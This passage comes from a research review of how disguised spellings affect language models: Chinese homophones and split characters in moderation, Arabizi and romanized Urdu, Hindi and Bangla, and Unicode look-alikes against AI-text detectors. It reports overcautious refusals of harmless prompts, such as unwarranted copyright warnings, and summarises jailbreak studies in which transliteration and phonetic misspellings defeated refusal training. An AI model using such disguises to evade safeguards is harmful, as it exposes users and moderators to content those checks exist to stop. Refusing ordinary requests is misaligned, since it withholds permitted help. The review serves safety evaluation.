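GPT-4o was much worse at recognising disguised text when the same instructions were in English. Its detection rate fell from 49% to 21% for homophones, but only from 81% to 77% for the original sentences. Other models were less sensitive to the language of the instructions. GLM-4-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, averaged 74% across the eight changes with Chinese instructions and 73% with English ones. Xiao and colleagues also found that Chinese instructions worked better for Chinese text, but GPT-4o scored only slightly higher on homophones with Chinese instructions (0.727) than with English ones (0.709).

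The wording of the instructions can matter as much as their language. Yang and colleagues tried a shorter and a longer version of their Chinese instructions on three models. Qwen-turbo detected 86% of the similar characters with the main version, 47% with the short one and 58% with the long one. GPT-4o-mini detected 44% of the homophones with the main version and 18% with the long one. Yang and colleagues don't give false alarm rates for these versions, so models may catch more toxic text with the main version partly because they flag more text of every kind.

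The main version also told models to mark a sentence as harmless if its meaning was unclear and it contained no insult or discrimination. A model that couldn't decipher a word was therefore following instructions when it marked the sentence as harmless. This rule probably accounts for some of the misses but not most, since models usually detected even less with the short version, which lacked the rule.

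### What ten examples taught a model

To improve recognition, Yang and colleagues showed models examples of disguised text. In one method, they put ten examples of each disguise in the prompt, each with the correct label and a short explanation. In another, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (continued its training) on 10, 20 or 40 examples. A third method, described in an appendix, instructs the model to look for signs of toxicity, restore the original spelling, and only then judge the sentence, without any extra training.

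| GPT-4o-mini | Split characters detected | Initials detected | False alarm rate | Misinterpretation rate, split characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 59.0% | 50.5% | 2.7% | Not given |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 4.0% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 30.6% | 74.1% |
| Restore, then judge | 97.3% | 93.6% | 3.2% | 47.8% |

The fine-tuned model had a high detection rate, but it also flagged nearly a third of the harmless sentences. Training on more examples didn't help. The false alarm rate was 32.8% with 20 examples and 31.3% with 40.

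Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, of which 50 are toxic and written with split characters. GPT-4o-mini without help would catch about 30 of them and wrongly flag 26 harmless posts. The fine-tuned version would catch 49 but wrongly flag 291, so about six in seven posts it flagged would be harmless. If instructed to restore the spelling first, the model would also catch 49 but wrongly flag only 30.

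The misinterpretation rate helps to explain what the model had learned. Native speakers measured it by comparing the model's account of each disguised sentence with the real meaning. In one case, the writer had split 猴 (hóu, "monkey") into 犭侯. The model, which had seen ten examples in its prompt, correctly flagged the sentence but mistook the word for 狗 (gǒu, "dog"), which has the same left-hand part.

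After fine-tuning, the model flagged 98% of sentences with split characters but misread the characters in 74% of the cases checked. It must have relied on something else to flag most of them, most likely the odd spelling. Yang and colleagues call this overcorrection. In one of their examples, a harmless post used emoji to praise someone for running five kilometres a day and joked that the writer's own leg would break. The fine-tuned model called it toxic, citing the emoji and the breaking leg.

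A tendency to treat odd spelling as toxic explains only part of the increase in false alarms. The program hadn't respelled the harmless sentences in the test, so the fine-tuned model had also become more likely to label ordinary posts toxic. Ten examples in the prompt produced almost the same misinterpretation rate as fine-tuning but few extra false alarms, so misinterpretation alone doesn't cause the false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many of the fine-tuning examples were harmless. If most were toxic, the model may simply have learned to answer "toxic" more often.

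The misinterpretation rates are also less certain than the detection rates. The paper gives no sample sizes, but its rates after fine-tuning, 74.07% for split characters and 62.96% for initials, match 20 and 17 cases out of 27, so the samples were probably small. It also gives no rate for the model before any help, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made the model's reading worse or just failed to improve it. Forty examples are also very few, and training on thousands of variants, including harmless ones, could have a different effect.

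### Respellings by real users

*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) examines substitutions made by people rather than chosen from a table by a program. Its 500 comments come from the Chinese platform RedNote, where users had replaced words with others that sound alike. Half are offensive, and half are harmless wordplay or typing errors, such as 我不李姐 ("I don't Miss Li"), where 李姐 (lǐ jiě) sounds like 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand"). CNTP has no harmless comments like these for comparison.

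GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments. It flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless ones, so it clearly didn't treat unusual spelling as a sign of toxicity. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, missed fewer offensive comments (104) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (38). Guo and colleagues had no normally spelled versions of the comments, so we can't tell from their test how many of the misses were due to the respelling.

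Substitutes written in Chinese characters were again the hardest to recognise. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.574 on these, compared with 0.891 on words replaced with Latin letters. The higher score seems to conflict with the CNTP results, where pinyin initials hurt recognition. The results probably differ because real users mostly use well-known abbreviations, which a model can learn from its training data, while the CNTP program abbreviated whatever toxic word it was given.

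Asking models to reason step by step before answering made them miss more offensive comments. GPT-4o's misses rose from 141 to 157. One comment appeared to say that a building was sheltered from the wind but sounded like an insult when read aloud. GPT-4o reasoned from the literal meaning, explaining that the sentence described a building, and wrongly concluded that it contained no offensive homophones.

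Adding a pinyin transcription to the text helped somewhat. GPT-4o's misses fell from 141 to 125, and its false alarms rose from 6 to 9. Guo and colleagues present this as correcting *ToxiCloakCN*, which had concluded that pinyin did not help. But the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions, and pinyin seems to help models that can already use it. In the earlier test, pinyin lowered the scores of the three smaller models or left them unchanged, while GPT-4o's score on homophones rose from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions.

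### Newer models

The best evidence on models newer than GPT-4o comes from *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 980 posts with two kinds of disguise. One is character splitting. The other replaces parts of a character with similar-looking symbols from another script. For example, 加 (jiā, "add"), made up of 力 and 口, becomes カロ, two Japanese katakana letters. The test doesn't cover homophones, the hardest disguise in the earlier studies.

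The design fixes two weaknesses of CNTP. The researchers disguised harmless posts as well as toxic ones, and they kept only substitutions that people could decipher. Two readers who saw 572 altered characters without context named the original character 99% of the time.

Across all tests, the disguises raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.7. Disguising the whole post raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. The increase in both kinds of error is consistent with the models having trouble reading the text, rather than just becoming more lenient or more suspicious.

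Wang and colleagues also counted how many of a model's correct decisions survived the disguise. The average was 75.7%, but models differed widely. These are the results for a smaller set of 157 posts, with every suitable character altered and no warning in the prompt:

| Model | Correct decisions kept, split characters | Correct decisions kept, symbols from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 91.5% |
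| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |

Gemini's result suggests that split characters are nearly a solved problem for at least one model. The lower figures are harder to interpret because the test uses four labels, two of them for harmful posts. A model that changes a correct "hostile" label to "abusive" is counted as wrong even though it still flags the post. The human annotators also agreed only modestly on the labels before discussing them (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

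Models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when the researchers changed only the words that determined a post's label, and 81.6% when they changed only the surrounding text. Unusual spelling can therefore affect a decision even when the important words are unaltered. Warning models that the text might be disguised raised the share of correct decisions kept by only one or two percentage points.

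Models miss toxic Chinese when it is worded indirectly, as well as when its spelling is disguised. Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harder to Defend* that GPT-5.4 labelled 58.5% of a sample of toxic CNTP texts as safe, Claude Opus 4.6 49.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.5%. Commercial moderation services from Tencent and Baidu passed about 88%. Yang and colleagues used different instructions and a different sample, so these figures don't show whether models have improved since GPT-4o. For texts that expressed hostility indirectly, a surface disguise raised the average miss rate only from 68.4% to 69.5%, perhaps because an implied insult contains few telltale words to disguise.

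### Recognising harm and refusing it

These results don't measure whether models refuse harmful requests. A moderation prompt contains an instruction to look for toxic content, but a user's harmful request does not. A model might therefore recognise a disguised insult when told to look for one and still answer a disguised harmful request. It might instead miss the insult and also misread the request, giving a useless but harmless answer.

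*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is that year's main measurement of refusal on disguised Chinese requests. It tested ten small models from Chinese developers, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, on about 900 harmful questions in six areas, including fraud, privacy and medical misinformation. The disguises were pinyin, homophones and similar characters, added symbols or emoji, and invisible characters. A guard model judged the answers. Roughly one in three disguised questions received an unsafe answer.

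To find out how much the disguise contributed, the researchers asked the same questions in normal spelling. For open-ended questions, the disguise raised Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers by 71% in relative terms, so a rate of 30% would become about 51%. The rate rose by 66% for Pangu-7B and by 34% for Qwen3-1.7B, but fell by 12% to 15% for the three Hunyuan models. Zhou and colleagues say the weaker models already gave many unsafe answers to normally spelled questions, which left little room for an increase. That doesn't explain a decrease, and some of these models may have misread the disguised questions and given harmless answers.

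These comparisons combine all the disguises, so they can't show whether homophones weaken refusal more than pinyin does. They even include invisible characters, which don't respell anything. The models are also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. There is very little public evidence on how large current models respond to disguised Chinese requests, and the moderation results are a poor substitute.

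Zaghouani and colleagues have built a dataset, ChiSafe-PAS, that could help fill this gap, but they haven't tested any models on it. Its 1,897 human-written prompts concern self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud, and political satire. They fall into nine categories of disguise, several of which are unrelated to script.

The dataset's main contribution is that it distinguishes three correct responses. A model should refuse requests for harmful instructions, redirect people in distress towards support, and answer harmless messages. In one harmless message, the writer describes relieving stress by punching a "zhen头", which is 枕头 (zhěntou, "pillow") with its first character in pinyin. A model that recognises the violent verb but not the disguised word might needlessly refuse or offer a crisis line.

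The labels are unevenly distributed. Of the 1,544 prompts with complete labels, 844 are labelled for refusal, 587 for redirection and only 113 for a normal answer. All 501 drug prompts are labelled for refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on them. All 397 satirical prompts are labelled for redirection. This is debatable, since Zaghouani and colleagues consider satire harmless and a user who asks for a satirical fable presumably wants one. A second person checked the labels but didn't assign them independently, so there is no measure of how often two native speakers would agree on the right response. Another 353 prompts, all about self-harm or violence, still lack complete labels.

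## Romanized writing, from Arabizi to Roman Urdu

Most people who type Arabic, Urdu, Hindi or Russian in Latin letters never learned any rules for it, whereas pinyin has official spelling rules that children learn at school. Many picked up the habit on devices without a keyboard for their own script. They spell words roughly as they sound, so two people may spell the same word differently.

Romanization writes a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script. The Hindi sentence मुझे पानी चाहिए ("I need water") becomes "mujhe paani chahiye". Many people also mix in English words, as in "mujhe water chahiye", which can make it hard to tell which language a word belongs to. "Main" means "I" in romanized Hindi, and a language model may receive the same token for it as for the English word "main".

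### Reversible schemes and improvised spelling

*Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) contrasts everyday spelling with Buckwalter's standard scheme, which gives every Arabic letter its own Latin symbol so that software can restore the original exactly. The scheme uses "t" for ت and "T" for ط, so تين ("figs") becomes "tyn" and طين ("mud") becomes "Tyn". It suits software better than people, who would have to learn that a capital letter stands for a different consonant.

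Arabizi is the informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits. The digits stand for sounds that English and French lack. Writers use 3 for ع, which looks like a reversed 3, and 7 for ح, so عين ("eye") can be "3ein" and حلو ("sweet") can be "7elw". Most writers don't distinguish ت from ط, so تين ("figs") and طين ("mud") both become "tin".

Vowels add to the ambiguity. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, while Arabizi writers include them and often spell short and long vowels alike. "Matar" can therefore mean rain or an airport. Other languages have similar pairs:

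| Romanized word | Language | Possible originals |
|---|---|---|
| matar | Arabic | مطر ("rain"), مطار ("airport") |
| kam | Hindi | कम ("less"), काम ("work") |
| ugol | Russian | угол ("corner"), уголь ("coal") |
| tixi | Greek | τύχη ("luck"), τείχη ("walls") |

A program needs the rest of the sentence to choose between them, as a human reader does.

One word can also have many spellings. The Urdu word for "what" appears as "kia", "kya" or "keeya", according to *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025). Some writers choose letters by shape instead of sound, as *Phonetic and Visual Priors for Decipherment of Informal Romanization* (2020) shows for Russian, Arabic and Greek. In Russian хорошо ("good"), х can become "h" or "kh" by sound or "x" by shape, and ш can become "sh" by sound or "w" by shape. These choices alone give six spellings,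 from "khorosho" to "xorowo". Greek writers spell θάλασσα ("sea") as "thalassa" by sound or "8alassa" by shape.

Realistic test material is therefore hard to produce with a conversion table. Most safety studies have put less effort into romanization than *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025), for which three native speakers corrected GPT-5's romanization of 2,000 idioms until the spelling looked natural.

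### The 2024 Arabizi study

In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024), Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues tested whether refusal training in Arabic also covers Arabic written in Latin letters. They translated 520 harmful English prompts into standard Arabic, proofread them, and converted them letter by letter into three Latin forms. The Arabic word for "sweet" becomes "7lw" in Arabizi with digits, "hlw" without digits, and "ḥlū" in the accented transliteration that language learners use. They sent all versions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reviewed the answers manually.

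| Model | Written form | Refused | Only translated or converted | Misunderstood | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Standard Arabic | 95.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | Arabizi with digits | 17.1% | 18.5% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | Arabizi without digits | 32.3% | 11.2% | 46.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | Accented transliteration | 35.8% | 23.5% | 28.7% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Standard Arabic | 99.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
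| Claude 3 Sonnet | Arabizi with digits | 44.8% | 1.4% | 52.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Arabizi without digits | 60.8% | 1.7% | 32.9% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Accented transliteration | 90.2% | 0% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

Both models sometimes answered a transliterated request that they had refused in standard Arabic. But in most cases where a model stopped refusing, it had misunderstood the request. In Arabizi with digits, GPT-4's refusals fell by 78 percentage points, while its unsafe answers rose by only one point. One model responded to a question about a bomb with instructions for making an Egyptian dessert of that name.

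The test text also differed from what people type. Because Arabic script omits short vowels, the letter-by-letter conversion omitted them too. It turned قلم ("pen") into "8lm", where many people would write "qalam" or "2alam". This conversion may have caused some of the misunderstandings. GPT-4 might have understood real Arabizi better, and refused or helped more often. Native speakers also rarely use accented transliteration, the form that produced the most unsafe answers from GPT-4.

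Al Ghanim and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate particular words with particular responses. When prompts were in accented transliteration, at least 14% of Claude's refusals cited copyright, although the requests had nothing to do with it. Claude gave a copyright warning when asked for a blog post about friendship and love, for example. The warnings tended to appear when a prompt combined a verb such as "write" or "create" with a noun such as "article" or "song". GPT-4, when asked in standard Arabic for false news, refused and called itself a Google assistant. Changing a few letters or adding words to a prompt sometimes led a model to answer a request it had refused.

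These observations show that the models reacted to particular word combinations. The researchers couldn't establish that these associations caused the unsafe answers, because they had no access to the models' internal activity or training data. In another test, they told GPT-4 to restore the text, translate it into English and then answer. Unsafe answers to accented transliteration fell from 12.1% to 0.8%, and direct refusals rose from 13.3% to 49.8%. GPT-4 could evidently work out many of the requests it had previously misread or answered, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain its earlier responses.

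### Later tests on Arabizi

Both models are long out of date. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five small open models and included harmless prompts, which the 2024 study lacked. They used 210 harmful prompts and 520 harmless ones, and about half of the harmless prompts were on sensitive subjects. GPT-4o-mini converted the prompts to Arabizi. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

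| Model | Harmful, standard Arabic | Harmful, Arabizi | Harmless, standard Arabic | Harmless, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 83.8% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 45.0% |
| Fanar 9B | 93.3% | 43.8% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2% | 22.9% | 6.0% | 14.6% |

Llama was the most robust on harmful prompts, but it also refused half of the harmless ones. Fanar, which was built for Arabic, answered almost all harmless Arabizi prompts but refused fewer than half of the harmful ones. All five models became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

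Zbib and colleagues then gave each model further safety training, using harmful and harmless prompts in standard Arabic. Afterwards, on a large test set mostly in standard Arabic, the models refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts. In Arabizi, they refused between 35% (Qwen2.5 3B) and 89% (Llama). All five models refused more harmful Arabizi prompts than before, but Llama's refusal rate rose by only 4.8 percentage points on these and by 7.5 points on harmless Arabizi prompts. Training in the standard script therefore helped with Arabizi to some extent, but for Llama the additional refusals of harmless prompts probably outweighed the benefit.

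The Arabizi figures are less reliable than the others. The automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 77.5% of Arabizi responses, compared with 90% for standard Arabic. The reviewers found 22 of 30 converted prompts natural or mostly natural, and two invalid or changed in meaning. The judge recorded only whether a model refused, so the responses counted as non-refusals include confused answers as well as harmful ones.

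### Distress and threats in Roman Urdu

A model needs to notice when someone is in distress, even though refusal is the wrong response. In *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, Jamil and Rafi (2026) tested whether models detect distress and other risks, using 400 statements in four categories: passive suicidal thoughts (not wanting to live, without a plan to act), psychological distress, threats, and emotional manipulation. Each statement appears in English, in Roman Urdu mixed with English words, and in Roman Urdu with almost no English. Three bilingual speakers checked the wording. Jamil and Rafi asked seven models whether each message contained any of these risks, and the correct answer was always yes.

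The percentages below are the shares of messages that each model flagged. "Grok, reasoning" works through a problem before answering.

| Model | Suicidal thoughts, English | Suicidal thoughts, mixed | Suicidal thoughts, Roman Urdu | All categories, English | All categories, Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 89% | 96% | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 81% | 91% | 53% | 57% |
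| Grok, reasoning | 97% | 69% | 88% | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 78% | 86% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok, without reasoning | 96% | 62% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 59% | 77% | 45% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 30% | 53% | 40% | 17% |

The largest drops were for passive suicidal thoughts, where the average fell from 93% in English to 81% in Roman Urdu and 67% in mixed text. Someone who writes that they are only waiting, rather than living, uses no alarming word, so the model has to interpret the whole sentence. All seven models did worse on mixed text than on Roman Urdu, even though mixed text contains more English, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the difference.

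Across all four categories, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the reasoning version of Grok flagged slightly more messages in Roman Urdu than in English, so Jamil and Rafi's results don't fully support their conclusion that detection is consistently lower in Roman Urdu. They also found reasoning models more robust. The reasoning version of Grok flagged 73% of Roman Urdu messages, compared with 48% for the other version, but it was the only model they identified as a reasoning model, and GPT-4o mini, which doesn't use reasoning, did better.

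Without harmless messages, a high score could mean either that a model detects risk well or that it flags most messages. Some of the labels are also debatable. One example of manipulation is a person who "presents disagreement as unnecessary drama", and a model could reasonably see no risk in it. Such labels may be why GPT-4o flagged only about 39% of English messages outside the suicidal category.

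The study has no version in Urdu script either, so its comparison with English changes both the language and the script. Changing the language alone can have a large effect. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests that each included a web address. The models agreed to fetch the page for 46.9% of the English requests and for an average of 67.4% of the same requests in six other languages.

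*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) did include Urdu script, and its results suggest the opposite. Five models labeled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then labeled English translations of the same posts. Labels changed least often for Roman Urdu, alone or mixed with English, and more often for Urdu script. But each written form came from a different collection of posts, so the difference may be due to the content. A model can also give the same wrong label to a post and its translation, so fewer changes don't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

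Paired tests in Bangla suggest that the effect of romanization depends on the model. In the *BanglaShield* tests, six models labelled an average of 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe, and romanization raised that share to 63.4%. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), however, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b correctly interpreted 96% of derogatory expressions in romanized Bangla and 79% in Bangla script, perhaps because its training data contained more romanized Bangla.

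### Misspelled keywords and their tokens

Informal spelling also affects English words in romanized text. A Hindi speaker might write "dezain" for "design", which sounds right but gives the model different tokens. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, used such misspellings to study how refusal depends on tokenization. They rewrote 460 harmful English prompts in a mixture of romanized Hindi and English, then misspelled the sensitive words by sound. Four models answered the original, mixed and misspelled versions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were harmful.

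| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, mixed | Harmful answers, mixed and misspelled | Relevant answers, mixed and misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

The last column shows the share of non-refusals that addressed the original request. GPT-4o-mini and Llama understood nearly all the misspelled prompts, yet gave harmful answers about twice as often as they did for normally spelled mixed text. This is a clearer failure of refusal training than the Arabizi results, where most of the missing refusals occurred because the models misunderstood the prompts. Gemma and Mistral understood the misspelled prompts less well, which is probably why they gave harmful answers less often. OpenAI's separate moderation service flagged about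 61% of the English prompts but only 7% of the misspelled ones.

To find out why Llama stopped refusing, Aswal and Jaiswal used integrated gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to a refusal, in the input layer and in three later layers. In English and in normally spelled mixed text, the sensitive English words contributed strongly. When misspelled, these words split into short fragments that contributed little.

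This fits the idea that refusal training taught Llama to react to familiar tokens, while its much larger general training taught it to read many spellings. But the researchers analysed only prompts for which misspelling had worked especially well, and in their main example they had also replaced one English keyword with a Hindi expression. Misspelling a word changes both how it splits into tokens and how often that spelling appeared in training, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. Splitting a correctly spelled word into the same kind of fragments would be a better test of the effect of tokenization.

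### Medical messages without an attacker

Romanized text can cause harm even when nobody is trying to evade a safeguard. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian charity that advises pregnant women and new mothers. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. The researchers asked eight models to label each of 3,153 messages, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to decide.

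Across models and languages, scores were on average 8.6% lower on romanized messages than on native script. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels according to how common each label is. GPT-4o lost less than most, dropping from 78.5 on native script to 75.9 on romanized text, while Alibaba's Qwen3-80B fell from 78.2 to 70.5.

People who write in Latin letters might also send different kinds of messages, so Khullar and colleagues ran a paired test, using GPT-4o to translate 453 English health prompts into each language in both native and romanized script. The romanized versions scored 5.4 points lower on average. Converting the real romanized messages back to native script also raised GPT-4o's score to 80.1 and Qwen's to 78.0, so the romanized spelling probably caused most of the difference.

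Some of the errors occurred even though the model had understood the message. The researchers had another model check whether Qwen3-32B's reasoning, produced before it chose a label, captured what the user had written. The reasoning was adequate in 73% of the errors on real romanized Hindi messages but in only 26% for Telugu, so most of the Telugu errors began with misreading. On the prompts in the paired test that the model had understood in both forms, native script scored 74.8 and romanized text 70.9. This gap is smaller than the overall penalty, but misreading doesn't explain it.

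For example, GPT-4o labelled a romanized Hindi question about what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy as too vague. It had identified the question as a general inquiry with no symptoms, which should have made it a non-emergency. It correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script.

This was also the most common additional error. The four best models labelled 25.2% of romanized non-emergencies too vague, compared with 12.8% of those in native script. They recognised emergencies almost equally often in both forms (65.4% and 66.8%). They were more likely to label romanized emergencies too vague, but less likely to dismiss them as non-emergencies. A "too vague" label might do little harm if it leads to a quick follow-up question, but it could be dangerous if it leads to a long wait for a human adviser.

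Khullar and colleagues estimate that the penalty could cause nearly 2 million additional errors at the charity. They multiplied the 41 million people its programmes have reached by 56%, the romanized share of their sample, and by 8.6%. The estimate assumes that each person sends one message and that a model labels it. The sample was designed to cover all the languages, so its romanized share may differ from that of all the charity's messages.

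## Look-alike letters and leetspeak

A message in Arabizi or Roman Urdu is visibly written in Latin letters. Replacing a letter with a look-alike from another script hardly changes the word's appearance, so a reader has no reason to suspect the substitution. In leetspeak, someone who writes "57r4wb3rry" expects the reader to notice the digits and still read "strawberry".

### One word in several sets of code points

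Latin, Greek and Cyrillic share many letter shapes. The small o is U+006F in Latin, U+03BF in Greek and U+043E in Cyrillic. Cyrillic also has close matches for a (U+0430), c (U+0441), e (U+0435), p (U+0440) and x (U+0445). Greek has fewer small letters that match, but 14 of its 24 capitals look like Latin ones.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a technical standard known as UTS 39, uses the word "Circle" as an example. The table shows four of the word's versions and the size of each in bytes.

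| Form | Code points | Bytes | Counts as mixed-script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (Latin) | U+0043, 0069, 0072, 0063, 006C, 0065 | 6 | No |
| СігсӀе (Cyrillic) | U+0421, 0456, 0433, 0441, 04C0, 0435 | 12 | No |
| Сirсlе (both) | U+0421, 0069, 0072, 0441, 006C, 0435 | 9 | Yes |
| Circ1e (with a digit) | U+0043, 0069, 0072, 0063, 0031, 0065 | 6 | No |

In the all-Cyrillic form, г resembles an r only roughly. In most fonts, nobody could tell the mixed form from the original.

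As in the "strawberry" example, the Cyrillic letters prevent the tokenizer from using its usual tokens. It splits the mixed form into short pieces, such as "ir", a lone "l" and separate tokens for the Cyrillic letters, and this sequence hardly ever occurs in training text.

The last column of the table comes from a simple check in the standard. Software looks up which scripts each character belongs to and tests whether all the characters share at least one. Digits and punctuation count as part of every script. The check therefore catches a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, but not a word written entirely in Cyrillic or a Latin word with a digit in it. It also flags some ordinary words, such as the Russian "SIM-карта" ("SIM card").

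### Unicode's list of confusable characters

UTS 39 also lists confusable characters and maps each one to a standard form called its prototype. The prototype of the Cyrillic с is the Latin c, and the prototype of the single character œ is the pair "oe". The list has 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post on fake user names, *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*.

To compare two words, software turns each into a "skeleton". It separates accents from their letters, removes invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its prototype, and separates any accents the replacement introduced. If the skeletons match, the words are confusable. All four forms in the table have the skeleton "Circle", because the list also links the digit 1 to the letter l. For words that include Arabic or Hebrew, the software first puts the characters in the order they appear on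 screen.

The Unicode Consortium designed this comparison for names, such as web addresses and user names, where one wrong letter can lead someone to a fraudulent site. A registry that already has "circle" can refuse a new name with the same skeleton. The method gives only a yes or no, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, even if A and C look rather different. The Consortium accepts some false matches because measuring degrees of similarity would take far more computation.

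A confusable word may be innocent. Russian оса ("wasp"), for example, has the same skeleton as "oca", an edible root from the Andes. The Unicode Consortium warns that a program looking for any word with a look-alike in another script would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. Skeletons are meant for comparison, not display, so a filter that uses the list of confusables to rewrite whole messages can damage ordinary text.

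### Look-alikes and detectors of AI-written text

The most detailed measurements of look-alikes concern classifiers that detect whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) tested one based on RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often train as a classifier. It correctly identified 97.4% of 5,000 texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as machine-written. They then replaced 1.5% of the characters in each text with look-alikes.

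Replacing Latin a and e with their Cyrillic counterparts lowered detection to 13.6%. With the same number of replacements, changing only c lowered it to 36.9%, and changing only p lowered it to 42.3%. When Wolff and Wolff replaced every a and e, the detector recognised 0.26% of the texts.

Two of their other results suggest that whether a change is visible matters only to human readers. Replacing e with é, which anyone can see, lowered detection to 18.1%, nearly as far as the Cyrillic е did (16.1%). Common spelling mistakes in 5% of the words lowered it to 22.7%. In each case the detector received unusual tokens.

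Wolff and Wolff conclude that the detector had learned to recognize GPT-2's writing and classed everything else as human. A separate measurement supports this. They had a smaller version of GPT-2 predict each word and recorded how far down its ranked predictions the actual word came. The average position was 14 for machine-written text, 128 for human text, and 371 for machine-written text with look-alikes. By this measure, the altered text was less like a machine's writing than human text was, although people don't write in a mixture of English and Cyrillic letters.

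A newer test found a smaller effect. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, used a RoBERTa detector trained on more varied text and replaced an increasing share of the letters:

| Substitution rate | Average letters replaced per text | AI-written texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 87% |
| 10% | 30 | 68% |
| 15% | 45 | 60% |
| 20% | 60 | 59% |
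| 30% | 89 | 59% |

Detection fell quickly and then levelled off. Creanga and Dinu attribute the fall to rare and unknown tokens, and detection recovered almost completely when they changed the look-alikes back to Latin letters. That doesn't explain why detection stopped falling at 59%. Perhaps this detector tends to label unfamiliar text "AI-written". At its normal setting, it also gave that label to 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. The older detector tended to label text "human", so unfamiliar tokens could make nearly all its decisions wrong. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports that 30% of altered texts escape detection at the normal setting, rather than 41%, and doesn't explain the difference.

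Results from AI-text detectors show that look-alikes can defeat a classifier, but they can't be used to estimate how often a guard model misses harmful text. An AI-text detector relies on patterns in the wording, whatever the subject, and look-alikes disturb those patterns directly. A harm classifier has to recognise the subject, and a few unaltered words may be enough for that. If recognition depends on one word, though, a single replaced letter might hide it. Tests of look-alikes on harm classifiers are much rarer.

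### Arabic letters and their dots

Arabic has look-alikes within its own script. Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani (2026), in *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness*, explain that its 28 letters have only 19 basic shapes, and dots distinguish the letters that share one. For example, ب (b), ت (t) and ث (th) differ only in their dots, and ن (n) and ي (y) also take the same shape at the start or in the middle of a word. The earliest Arabic manuscripts had no dots, so readers relied on memory and context.

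*Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* (Rom and Bar, 2021) describes social media users who have gone back to this practice. They use special keyboards and apps to write without dots, mainly so that automatic filters won't classify their posts as offensive. Most native speakers can apparently still follow the text, though some words become ambiguous. For example, both نجار ("carpenter") and بحار ("seas") become ٮحار, and readers have to rely on the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. The first letter of ٮحار is U+066E, a dotless character that modern Arabic doesn't otherwise use.

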